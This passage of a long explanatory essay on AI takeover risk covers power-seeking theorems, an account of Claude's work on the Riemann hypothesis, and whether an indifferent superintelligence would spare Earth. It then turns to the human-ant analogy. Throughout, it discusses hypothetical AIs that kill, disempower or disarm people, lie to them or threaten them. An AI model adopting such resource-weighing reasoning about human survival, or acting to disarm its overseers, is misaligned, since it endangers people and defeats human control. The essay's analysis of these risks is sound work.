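The theorems do not assume greed, malice or even a desire to survive. But they count goals, so the result depends on which goals are included. An AI that wants only the twin prime conjecture to be true gives every outcome the same score, so it has no reason to avoid shutdown. Developers also don't pick goals at random. If training strongly favours a few goals, we may learn little about them from a feature that most possible goals share.

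In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) criticizes the broader thesis by asking which choices an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to make. He finds that it would tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are, and allow it more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources, and concludes that the thesis at best weakly supports the prediction of catastrophe.

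*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* takes a middle position. It accepts the claim that power is useful for many goals, but points out that we often can't tell which of two options offers more power without knowing what the agent wants. Given a choice between owning a gold mine and owning a library, the number theory AI might gain more power from the library. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power, because an agent that can have both the mine and the library doesn't need to choose.

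The theorems also describe optimal behaviour, and trained systems are not optimal. Turner himself argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training a system with a reward does not generally produce a system that wants the reward. So a theorem about what is optimal under most rewards does not by itself predict what AI will do. The theorems seem to me most useful for explaining why a capable AI with an unknown, open-ended goal is worrying, and much less useful for estimating how likely developers are to build one.

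### The Riemann hypothesis, proved

Minsky's case remained imaginary for decades because no machine could make a serious attempt on the hypothesis until 2026. In August of that year, Anthropic reported that Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. The hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Claude failed to prove this, but proved that at least 67.2 per cent of them do, up from the previous record of 41.6 per cent.

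Claude's behaviour was nearly the reverse of what Minsky feared. After 650 of its ideas failed, Sumner had to ask it to try again. It then spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself, while Sumner sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Anthropic thinks these messages helped it overcome its doubt that it could make progress. Afterwards Claude recommended that a human number theorist check its work. It produced 31 million tokens of output over the two sessions, and Anthropic reports no attempt to get more computers.

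Alpöge announced the full proof on 20 November. Borretti (2026), in *Re*, quotes him saying that as a student he secretly planned to work on the problem decades later. In the longer extracts in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes steering the work towards combining two ideas that had worked on a simpler problem, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, about six weeks.

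A day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the steps. Two of those programs have themselves been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

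People stopped there and said they had full confidence. A machine trying to maximize the chance that the proof was correct could run the checks again in case a computer had made an error, then write new checkers, then examine the set theory behind the proof. Each step would add less confidence than the one before, as in the computing example, and the machine would stop only if further steps had some downside for it.

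The proof does count against one part of Minsky's story, the idea that a problem this hard might require a planet's worth of computers. Nobody outside Anthropic seems to know how much computing power the work took, and Grey Enlightenment's blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) complains that Alpöge did not say. The amount was plainly within the means of one company, but this was hard to know beforehand. About five weeks before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao guessed that a proof might come in 2050. A machine as unsure as Tao about the difficulty of the problem might have concluded that it needed far more hardware than it did.

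The episode is much weaker evidence about what an AI would do to get a proof. Minsky's machine has the proof as its only goal, makes its own plans and can act on the whole world. Claude was working on a task a person had set, on computers a company had provided, and may have had no lasting wish for a proof. The episode does refute the claim that a machine able to prove the Riemann hypothesis must be a single-minded maximizer, but Minsky said only that such a machine might consume the Earth.

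Commentators disagree about what the proof implies for safety. Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, had named the hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. He thinks the methods should carry over to anything one can definitely test, which unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

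Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, accepts that AI is advancing very quickly but thinks it is lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act with broad independence in the real world. If he is right, people may be able to use AI's research ability to prepare for its independence. The time to do this could be short, since Snider notes that companies are also training their models to act independently.

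### What abstract work has already done to people

AI that works on pure mathematics already affects mathematicians a great deal, even though it takes nothing from them that Benson-Tilsen and Soares would count as a resource. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that AI has helped solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September 2026, and that academics are anxious about what this means for their field.

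Part of the worry is about careers. Mathematicians get no credit for an approach that fails, and Grey Enlightenment points out that they now have to decide whether a problem is worth years of work when an AI might solve it first.

Some leading mathematicians have a different complaint. According to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, Tao said that people had learned almost nothing mathematically from the Riemann proof, and added, "It’s like strip-mining the landscape." Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, said that mathematics is really about the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard is more hopeful, and thinks the proof could rank among the greatest results in the subject once people properly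 understand it.

An AI that wants only settled questions would pay very close attention to mathematics and still leave it in a state that many mathematicians would not have chosen. The harm would come from the AI's interest in the subject, as with the row in the Bit Universe that an agent cares about and rearranges. Mathematicians want to understand why theorems are true, and many also want to be the ones who find out. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge has said he intends to understand the argument himself and "to write it properly". The imagined number theory AI would have no reason to do that, because for its purposes the question would already be settled.

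## Would an indifferent AI spare the Earth because sparing it is cheap?

An AI that wanted far more hardware than people have ever built would find nearly all the raw material away from the Earth. The Sun holds more than 99.8 per cent of the solar system's mass, and the Earth about one part in 330,000. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimate that a civilization expanding at 99 per cent of the speed of light could collect about 2 × 10⁵² kilograms of matter, most of it dark matter. The Earth is less than one part in 10²⁷ of that.

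Many people find these proportions reassuring. Schmidhuber's prediction that machines would mostly live in space is one version of this reasoning. Some people who want faster AI development go further and say that even an AI that cared nothing for us would leave us alone, because the solar system is so big that the AI would have no use for the Earth.

### The price of the Earth's sunlight

An AI would also have a physical reason to put its machines in space. Nearly all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it away. Machines that gave off 1 per cent as much heat as the planet receives from the Sun, about 90 times humanity's current energy use, would warm the Earth by roughly 0.7 °C. A thousand times that much heat would make the planet hotter than an oven. In space, an AI could keep adding radiators to get rid of more heat.

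The usual design is a Dyson swarm, in which a vast number of collectors orbit the Sun and catch most of its light. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated in 2013 that self-replicating machines could build one in about 31 years by taking Mercury apart.

If the swarm caught all the light, the Earth would freeze. An AI that wanted to prevent this would have to give up the light that falls on the Earth, and that is easy to calculate. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius R, about 6,400 kilometres, with an area of πR². By the time sunlight gets here, it has spread over a sphere of radius d, about 150 million kilometres, with an area of 4πd². The Earth's share is

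πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. In a whole year, the Earth receives as much energy as the Sun gives off in about 14 milliseconds.

This assumes that the gap in the swarm follows the Earth around the Sun. If the AI instead kept a ring as wide as the Earth clear along the whole orbit, it would give up an area of 2πd × 2R. The share is then R / d, or about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. That is about 94,000 times the share lost to a moving gap, but it amounts to only 22 minutes of the Sun's output each year.

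Leaving a gap in the swarm for sunlight would not be enough by itself. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (2024) pointed out that the swarm would give off its waste heat as infrared radiation. If it did so evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much infrared as it now receives sunlight, which would make it about 50 °C hotter. The AI would have to aim its radiators elsewhere or build a shield. Sparing the Earth would then take more resources, though probably still a very small amount.

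### Why a small price might still go unpaid

In the essay, which also appears as MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky answers the argument from size. He compares the AI with Bernard Arnault, a French luxury-goods magnate who had about $170 billion. Earth receives the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of that fortune, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. He could spend $77 on a cookie, but his desire for the cookie would explain the purchase far better than his wealth would.

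Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did want people to live, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would sustain everyone alive. That is less than 1/200,000 of the sunlight reaching the Earth.

Readers objected that Arnault is a poor example because he gives a good deal to charity. One suggested a different story, in which Arnault takes over a small company that earns its founder $77 a year and builds it into one that earns $170 billion. The founder asks to keep receiving the $77, and most people would expect Arnault to agree, since she is asking only for what she already had. Another reader replied that every earlier AI model leading to the superintelligence could make a similar request. The founder's story is the better comparison with humanity's position, but it works because we expect a human billionaire to have some sense of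 fairness, and the argument from size was supposed to work without one.

In a 2023 essay, Soares again concluded, as he had with Benson-Tilsen in their region model, that an indifferent AI doesn't have to choose between the Earth and everything else, because it can use both. He also argued that the Earth's resources would let the AI do everything else sooner, and that people who had built one superintelligence might build another.

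The Earth would be a convenient source of material because the AI would start there, and because it contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets, a large part of the nearby supply of rock and metal. Soares suggested that an AI might also burn living things for fuel, but they hold little energy compared with sunlight. Burning all the carbon in living things, roughly 550 billion tonnes, would release about as much energy as the Earth gets from the Sun in a day and a half. The Sun gives off that much in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Burning living things would be worthwhile only for an AI in a great hurry with few solar collectors.

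Soares's argument about speed is more serious, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach. A probe leaving today at almost the speed of light could reach galaxies now up to about 16.5 billion light-years away, and each year of delay brings that limit about one light-year closer. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so each year the AI loses about 3 / 16.5 billion, or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, of everything it could reach, which is roughly one large galaxy.

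All of this assumes an AI that always wants more. Yudkowsky expects that kind because solving hard problems takes persistence, and he points out that the chess program Stockfish fights for every pawn without feeling any passion. A reader offered a counterexample in HexHex, a program trained only to win the board game Hex. Once a win is secure, HexHex doesn't take the quickest route to it. Its developers tried penalizing long games, but the penalty either had no effect or made the program play worse. HexHex is a small program, but it shows that a strong player need not take every available advantage. An AI like that might leave the Earth alone because it had no use for more resources, though it would have no objection to taking it either.

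### A little kindness from human data

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, wrote the best-known reply to Soares in the comments under his essay. He thought Soares had left out the most important question, whether an AI would care about people even a tiny amount. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and he expected that keeping the Earth livable would slow it down by about a month. Because these amounts are so small, he argued, even a faint preference about people, for or against, would matter more than the resources.

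People do have preferences this faint. A trillionth of the world's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that protecting wild places and respecting gods that most of those paying don't believe in. Christiano thinks humans give more than a millionth of their resources to the interests of weaker creatures, although evolution did not select them for kindness to other species.

He thinks an AI might be similar for several reasons. It learns to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and its training rewards it for treating people well. If its preferences are a messy mixture, there is a fair chance that kindness makes up a trillionth of them. Acting on a preference that small would use almost none of the AI's resources, so training would do little to remove it.

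Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent. Most of his worry was about AIs that fight each other, AIs too weak to take over without killing people, and AIs that want something incompatible with human life.

Soares replied that his essay was about an AI with no concern for people at all, and that he thought even slight concern unlikely. He also argued that an AI might care in the wrong way. If it set aside a trillionth of its resources to grant people's wishes, perhaps only the most careful people would end up alive and well, because it is easy to wish for something ruinous. He doubted that humans were kind in the sense Christiano meant, and thought that if we met a young alien species, we would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than give it what it wanted.

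Christiano answered that when people try to help a creature and find that it hates the help, they normally try something else. Soares said the discussion had led him to put somewhat more weight on the possibility that an AI would keep people and warp them to its taste, and less on the possibility that it would kill them.

Yudkowsky and Soares later gave a fuller answer in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*. They argue that an AI's preferences would interfere with each other. People who love nature might still want to change the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that was fond of humans would probably want to change them too. An AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity. Or it might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count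 nematode worms as people and build a paradise for them. These are illustrations, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it more likely that an AI would never acquire such a preference.

The examples show that slight care could go badly wrong. But an AI could leave people where they are without understanding much about human happiness, and one that valued people's freedom to run their own lives might do so. One participant in the discussion with Christiano doubted that an AI would keep any special concern for existing minds when it could make others it liked better.

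A commenter raised a harder objection, asking why an AI that picked up a trillionth of human kindness would not also pick up a trillionth of the human taste for cruelty or for power over others. Christiano had set that possibility aside to concentrate on AIs that care almost nothing either way. Kindness and cruelty are both plentiful in the human writing that AI learns from, so his argument needs a reason to expect kindness to outweigh cruelty. One possible reason is training that rewards an AI for treating people well, but nobody knows how long its effects would last in a superintelligence.

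### Two small numbers

The disagreement is easier to follow as a comparison between two quantities. Let w be the share of the AI's concern that goes to people staying alive, and let c be the share of everything it could otherwise get that it would lose by sparing them. Suppose that it values resources in proportion to their amount. If it spares people, it scores (1 − w)(1 − c) + w. If it doesn't, it scores 1 − w. Sparing them is better when

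w > (1 − w)c

and when both numbers are tiny this is almost the same as w > c. If people get a millionth of the AI's concern and cost it a billionth of its resources, it will spare them with plenty of room to spare. A totally indifferent AI has w = 0, so it won't pay any price, however low.

An AI that cares a little about people could have a w above or below c. It might prefer that people live, all else being equal, but still choose one extra galaxy over all of them. Since a year's delay means losing about one galaxy, that AI might wait a month for people but not several years.

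Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimates c in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. The table lists his figures beside the ones worked out above.

| What the AI would give up | Share lost | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight through a gap that follows the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | The Sun's light |
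| Sunlight through a ring along the Earth's orbit | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | The Sun's light |
| One year's head start | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Everything within reach |
| What it takes to preserve the Earth (Redwood Research) | under 10⁻⁹ | Everything within reach |
| What it takes to keep people only as software (Redwood Research) | around 10⁻¹² | Everything within reach |

For an AI that can travel between galaxies, the sunlight is a negligible loss, because the stars within reach have about 10²⁰ times the mass of the Sun. The delay is a far greater loss. The last two rows show another limit to slight care. An AI with a w of 10⁻¹¹ might scan people's brains and run them as software, which some would accept and others would regard as death. Greenblatt also considers an AI that boils the oceans but keeps people alive in a shelter.

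An AI in a hurry would give up much more by sparing people. If everything loses half its value with each month of delay, an AI that spends a month protecting people loses half of what it wants, so c is 0.5 and caring slightly about people wouldn't be enough to make it spare them. Greenblatt notes that an AI this impatient would also have less reason to take over, since much of the value would be gone by the time it succeeded.

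Rivalry could have the same effect. Going a month faster adds almost nothing to the total that AIs can get, but it may decide which of them gets it. Christiano thought this was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Competition could also reduce w, because AIs that spend resources on people would tend to fall behind AIs that don't. Slight care is therefore more likely to protect people if one AI is in charge, or if several have made agreements they can enforce.

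Even an AI with a large enough w might never act on it. People constantly fail to do things that take little effort and that they would be glad to have done, and Greenblatt thinks it possible, though unlikely, that an AI would fail to spare humanity in the same way.

Other parties could raise w. An AI might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for keeping humans alive. Another of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that it might suspect it was in a simulation built to test whether it would spare its creators. If the stakes were otherwise equal, a probability above one in 2.2 billion would be enough to outweigh the lost sunlight. But an AI could equally suspect a test that rewarded something else, so the suspicion helps people only if the AI thinks this test is more likely than the others.

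Greenblatt puts the chance of small but sufficient motivation at about 70 per cent. Including other ways people could die, he estimates a 25 per cent chance of extinction if misaligned AI takes over, with about half of all people dying on average. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects about 89 per cent to die. He thinks people would fight back, so an AI would be unlikely to kill them gradually as a by-product of its industry, and a takeover would probably end with either few deaths or no survivors. The two consider much the same factors, but their estimates differ this widely because nobody has a way to measure w.

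People who survived would also have almost nothing compared with what they might have had. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a later LessWrong essay, argues that a superintelligence could reshape the world without taking over the decisions of weaker minds. People in that future might run their own lives with a billionth of what humanity could otherwise have had.

### Would a patient AI wait?

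Most of what an AI would lose by sparing people comes from delay, so an AI that didn't mind waiting could spare them and lose even less. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković gave a reason why it might wait a very long time. They proposed the aestivation hypothesis, named after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer, to explain why we see no aliens. Their reasoning applies to any civilization that wants as much computation as possible, so it would also apply to an AI with that aim.

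Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is a constant and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. A computer can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, but it has to erase some bits to correct errors. Space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and it will keep cooling until it levels off near 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees in about 1.4 trillion years. The same energy would then allow about 10³⁰ times as many erasures, and a mind that could pause itself would not notice the wait. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the Earth's mass, turned into energy at that point, would power more computation than the observable universe would if it were used up today.

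An AI that accepted this reasoning could leave the Sun alone for now. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a typical star radiates less than a thousandth of its mass over its lifetime, so a sleeping civilization would gain little by putting out its stars. The Earth could keep its sunlight, and the AI could use the planet's material after people had gone.

Charles Bennett, one of the founders of the physics of computation, and two colleagues argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) that the reasoning is mistaken, because a computer doesn't have to dump its disorder into space. It uses up negentropy, the difference between how disordered something is and how disordered it could be. A hot rock beside a cold one has some negentropy, which is gone once they reach the same temperature. One bit of negentropy erases one bit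 of error at any time, whatever the temperature of space. The universe today is full of hot and cold things side by side, so a computer doesn't need to wait for space to cool.

Waiting would pay only after a civilization had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every difference within it. From then on, the number of bits it could erase would be proportional to

β − 1 − ln β

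where β is how many times hotter its matter is than space. If it acted when β was 10, it would get 6.7 units, and then almost nothing more, because using each slight further cooling as it came would yield next to nothing. If it waited until β was 100, it would get 94.4. Even at that stage, it could do better by trapping some of the background radiation in a container and putting the disorder there. Since the walls could be made of any insulating matter, inert rock would become worth having. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe is one more incentive to take control of as much of it as possible. They warn that their simple model leaves out features of the real universe that could undermine both sides' conclusions.

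Neither paper describes a mind that waits to acquire resources. Sandberg and colleagues expect a civilization to expand first, then leave machines to guard its territory while it sleeps. The machines would stop newcomers from doing anything that made the territory less valuable, such as sending out their own self-copying probes. People living under such a guard might keep their planet and their sunlight but never be allowed to settle another star. If Bennett and colleagues are right, an AI would have less reason to let the Sun keep shining into empty space, because that wastes negentropy.

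Small risks from people would also matter more to a patient AI. The Earth may stay habitable for about another billion years. If people had a one-in-a-billion chance each year of building a rival AI, the chance over that period would be about 63 per cent. The researcher Carl Shulman, who largely agrees with Christiano, argued that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person using far less than a trillionth of its resources. An AI that cared slightly about people might well do that, but one that didn't care at all would compare the resources needed to guard people with those needed to kill everyone, and killing everyone might take fewer.

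## Do humans ignore ants, and what does the comparison show about AI?

An AI that cared nothing for people might still have to choose between guarding and killing them. People have a similar choice with ants and mostly do neither, so writers on advanced AI often compare the two cases, but they draw opposite conclusions.

Schmidhuber finds the comparison reassuring. He told BCG that people don't kill ants just because they are smarter than ants. He added that ants still far outnumber people and have a "comparable" total weight.

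The physicist Stephen Hawking used ants to warn about AI in a 2015 Reddit Q&A, which the physicist Max Tegmark reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015). A teacher had complained that the media presented Hawking as a believer in "evil AI". Hawking agreed that they often got him wrong, and wrote that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He gave the example of a person in charge of a hydroelectric project who finds an anthill in the area to be flooded. "You're probably not an evil ant-hater who steps on ants out of malice," he wrote, but "too bad for the ants". According to the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018), his last book repeats the passage almost word for word. Tegmark tells the same story in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*.

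Both men assume that people have little against ants, but they disagree about what happens to the ants anyway. Biologists know a fair amount about how people affect ants.

### How many ants are there?

Schmidhuber was repeating a popular claim when he said that ants weigh about as much as people. In *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues (2022) combined 489 studies that sampled ants and estimated that there are about 20 quadrillion of them, or 2.5 million for each person. These ants contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon, compared with roughly 60 million tonnes in people, so they weigh about a fifth as much as we do.

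Figures from Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, lead to a similar answer. They estimate that the insects, mites and other arthropods in soil have a total dry weight of about 200 million tonnes, and that ants make up about a tenth of it. Carbon is roughly half of an animal's dry weight, so the ants contain about 10 million tonnes of carbon.

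Neither estimate is precise. Schultheiss and colleagues left out ants that live entirely underground and those in the far northern forests, because too few people have counted them, and they think the true total is probably higher. Even if Schmidhuber's figure is five times too high, he is right that ants are doing well in numbers.

The total does not show how many ants there would be without people, and nobody counted ants before farming began. Traps in parks and other urban green spaces caught fewer ants than traps in any other habitat, about a sixth as many as in savannas, which hints that people reduce ant numbers. Some of that difference may come from climate, since savannas are warm and many cities are not.

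### What people do to ants

People kill ants on purpose when the ants get in their way. Ships and trucks have carried ants around the world, and over 200 species now live outside their native ranges. Some of these species ruin crops, sting people or chew through electrical wires and start fires. *Economic costs of invasive alien ants worldwide* (2022) puts the costs reported since 1930 at $51.93 billion, of which $10.95 billion had occurred and the rest were predictions. Two species, the red imported fire ant and the little fire ant, accounted for more than 80 per cent of the total. The total includes $1.79 billion for controlling ants that had already invaded, but only $236 million for keeping them out.

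From 1957 the US government spent about two decades dropping poison from aircraft to eradicate the red imported fire ant, but it kept spreading. So ants survive partly because people are bad at exterminating them, not only because people leave them alone. A superintelligence might be much better at extermination.

Brazil has a real version of Hawking's dam. *Dataset of long-term monitoring of ground-dwelling ants* (Fernandes and de Souza, 2018) covers ants collected at six sites along the Madeira River, in the Amazon Basin, before and after a hydroelectric company filled a reservoir there. The researchers set up plots from the river's edge to 4 kilometres into the forest, collected 46,342 ants and sorted them into 324 kinds. More than a hundred dams already stood in the basin, but they know of no earlier study that followed ants through the filling of a reservoir.

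Most dam builders seem to have ignored ants, as Hawking's story suggests. But at this dam scientists studied them closely, and the company filled the reservoir anyway. The survey may help people plan later dams, but it did not save any nests below the waterline.

People probably harm far more insects by accident than on purpose. Crocker (2026), in *Ecological dark matter*, reports that the number of insects on land has fallen by an average of roughly 9 per cent per decade, although scientists dispute the size of the decline and it varies widely between places. At that rate, about 60 per cent would disappear in a century. The suspected causes include habitat loss, intensive farming, pesticides, climate warming, light at night and nitrogen pollution. Halsch, Elphick and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 175 reviews for *Meta-synthesis reveals interconnections among apparent drivers of insect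 biodiversity loss*, and Binghamton University reports that intensive farming was the cause scientists proposed most often.

Farmers who spray their fields are thinking about insects, at least the ones that eat their crops. But people also harm insects without any interest in them, as when they put up street lamps that hurt moths.

The 9 per cent figure covers insects in general, so it may not apply to ants. It also comes mostly from Europe and North America, where most long-running counts are. Schultheiss and colleagues estimate that 61 per cent of ants that forage among fallen leaves live in tropical rainforests and savannas, and Crocker notes that people have cleared or farmed about half of all tropical forest.

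### A colony, a species and all ants

Some ant species in Fiji have declined severely, even though ants as a whole remain abundant. Liu, Sarnat and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna*, studied the DNA of Fijian ants because growing and shrinking populations leave different traces in their genes. The study covered more than 4,100 museum specimens from 144 species, according to Mongabay's *Novel DNA research shows massive native ant decline over hundreds of years* (2026).

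Liu and colleagues found that 79 per cent of the ant species that live only in Fiji are in decline. The decline began after people arrived about 3,000 years ago and sped up in the last 300. Species that reached the islands recently are spreading. According to the University of Maryland's *New Study Shows Island Ant Communities in Sharp Decline*, the researchers can't identify the exact cause, but they think the newcomers are probably part of it. The few native species that are holding on tend to tolerate farmland and towns.

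Whether human inattention has harmed ants depends on which ants one means. The family as a whole has done well so far, but many species have not, and a new reservoir or car park destroys the colonies under it. Schmidhuber's figures cover the whole family, while Hawking's story is about one colony, so both can be right.

The survival of ants as a family is little reassurance for people, because ants include more than 15,700 named species and subspecies, while people are a single species on a single planet. In that respect humanity is more like one of Fiji's native ant species. People also resemble the ants that are spreading, because they can live almost anywhere, from deserts to the Arctic, but that adaptability would help only if an advanced AI left the world roughly livable.

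### Could we trade with ants?

When someone suggests that a superintelligence might trade with people, a common reply is that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), who leads the research group AI Impacts, thinks the usual explanation for this is broadly wrong. That explanation is that ants have nothing we want, and that if they did we could just take it.

Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue to a crack, tunnel under a garden to save people from digging a trench, or check inside a wall for smoke. People can't force them to do this work. Grace estimates a wage for it. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar, so she supposes that $5 a day would attract them. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram animal in about three weeks, or about 70 grams a day. She guesses that the floor of a small cafeteria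 collects less than 50 grams of crumbs a day, so the ants could clean it for $5 a day, which is less than people would charge.

Grace thinks the real obstacle is the lack of a shared language. People have no way to let ants know which job needs doing or that there would be payment for it, and an ant may not remember a promise for five minutes. If ants could understand even one message, that leaving the house at once would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, nobody would need to poison them. AI can already talk to people, so Grace concludes that the main obstacle to trade with ants would not apply to trade between AI and humans.

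Her argument refutes the idea that trade is impossible whenever one side is much weaker. It also changes Hawking's story, because an engineer who could talk to the ants could ask them to move. But people can talk to each other and still flood each other's homes. China moved more than a million people for the Three Gorges Dam reservoir. They got a warning and some compensation, but they could not refuse to move. They also had somewhere else to go, which people might not have if an AI wanted the whole surface of the Earth.

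Language also makes some kinds of force possible. We can't threaten ants into cleaning a pipe, but slaveholders used words to give orders to the people they enslaved. An AI that wanted human work could use language to offer wages or make threats.

### When one side can do everything

Grace points out that ants can do many things we can't, while an AI may eventually do everything better than we can, a difference that is bad for people. She adds that AI might become very powerful before then, and that people might keep some niche uses in the meantime.

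Some people expect trade between humans and AI to continue even once AI is better at everything, because of comparative advantage, a principle from the economist David Ricardo. In his example, a unit of cloth takes 100 hours to make in England and 90 in Portugal, and a unit of wine takes 120 hours in England and 80 in Portugal. If each country makes one unit of each, England works 220 hours and Portugal 170. If England instead makes two units of cloth and Portugal two of wine, and they swap one for one, England works 200 hours and Portugal 160. Both countries save labor, even though Portugal makes both goods faster.

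The LessWrong writer Sherrinford explains in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* that the theorem of comparative advantage assumes each side can refuse the deal and go on living as before. If the ruler of England conquered Portugal, he might still tell the Portuguese to make wine, but the Portuguese might gain nothing from it. Another LessWrong discussion, *Comparative advantage and AI*, adds that the theorem shows only that trading with the other side is at least as good as leaving it alone, not that trading is better than killing the other side and taking its property.

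The wage might also be too low to live on. A hectare of wheat feeds about 15 people for a year and yields around 2 kilowatts of food energy on average. Solar panels covering half of that hectare would supply about 200 kilowatts. If an AI could use that power to do more work than 15 people can, the field would be worth more to it as a power station than as a farm. People could still sell their work, but the AI might pay less for it than their food costs.

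People who owned the field could get around this by renting it to the AI and living on the rent. So in the long run they would depend less on being useful than on whether the AI respected their property. One discouraging precedent is that European colonists traded with Native Americans on a large scale and still took most of the land.

### If ants could give us orders

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants had somehow got people to obey them. He asks what the ants could have told people to do, and presents each version as a short memoir by a person who serves ants.

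| What the people may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | A disease wipes out colonies, and the people know no medicine |
| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They breed anteaters and release them beside colonies in order to kill them |
| Study anything, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
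| Tell the ants things, but not act | They can't explain infectious disease to an ant |
| Act on what they learn, but only in ways that ants would recognize | They steer sick ants away but may not use a fungicide, and many colonies collapse |
| Anything that leaves anthills and ant life as they are | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect ants, who stay on Earth and know nothing about it |
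| Whatever ants would want if they understood what people do | A council argues over theories of ant preferences and sends some ants off at nearly the speed of light |

These people spend much of their lives on ants, and the results are often terrible or absurd. Most worries about an advanced AI's attention are that it would think too little about people. Conitzer's examples show that an AI could think about people constantly and still do them little good if its instructions were too narrow for its abilities.

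Conitzer concludes that many current methods for making AI follow human wishes would fall short with a mind that far ahead of ours. He also gives reasons why research on these methods might still be worthwhile. AI might end up only somewhat smarter than people, or far better at a few things and worse at others, or it might be a good imitator that understands little. He doubts that people are close to the highest possible intelligence, since humans evolved so recently.

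People have one large advantage over Conitzer's ants in that they can understand a result without understanding how anyone achieved it. Most patients who take an antifungal drug couldn't explain its chemistry, but they know it is meant to kill the fungus and can refuse it. If an AI told people that it planned to breed predators and release them near cities, they would know to say no. This works only if the AI describes its plans honestly and in terms people can follow. Conitzer's point still holds for options that nobody could explain in human terms.

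### Where the comparison fails

People and AI differ from ants and people in several ways, and most of the differences could help or hurt.

| Difference | How it could help people | How it could hurt them |
|---|---|---|
| People build and train AI, but ants had no part in making humans | Training might make an AI care about people | Training might give it goals that nobody intended |
| People and AI share a language | An AI could warn people, bargain with them or take advice | An AI could lie to people or threaten them |
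| People can switch an AI off or damage it | It has a reason to offer them terms | It has a reason to disarm them |
| People could build a rival AI | It has a reason to keep them content | It has a reason to get rid of them |
| People and ants both need air, water and mild weather, but machines may not | Machines could live comfortably in space | An AI could ruin the climate without harming itself |

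People's ability to threaten an AI or build a rival matters most early on, when they still have some power. Humans don't need to reach an agreement with ants, because ants can't turn off the electricity or create a second humanity. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to the period when an AI still needs people, and a better one to a later period when it doesn't.

If people made the Earth too hot or too dry for every kind of ant, people would very probably die too. So by keeping the planet habitable for themselves, people have also kept it habitable for ants, without meaning to. An AI that ran on sunlight and could live in orbit wouldn't need a habitable Earth, so it would give people no such accidental protection.

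The best reason to hope that the comparison fails altogether is that developers can reward an AI for being kind to people, whereas evolution never rewarded our ancestors for being kind to ants. We can't learn how well such training works from how humans treat ants.

### Horses, bees and gut bacteria

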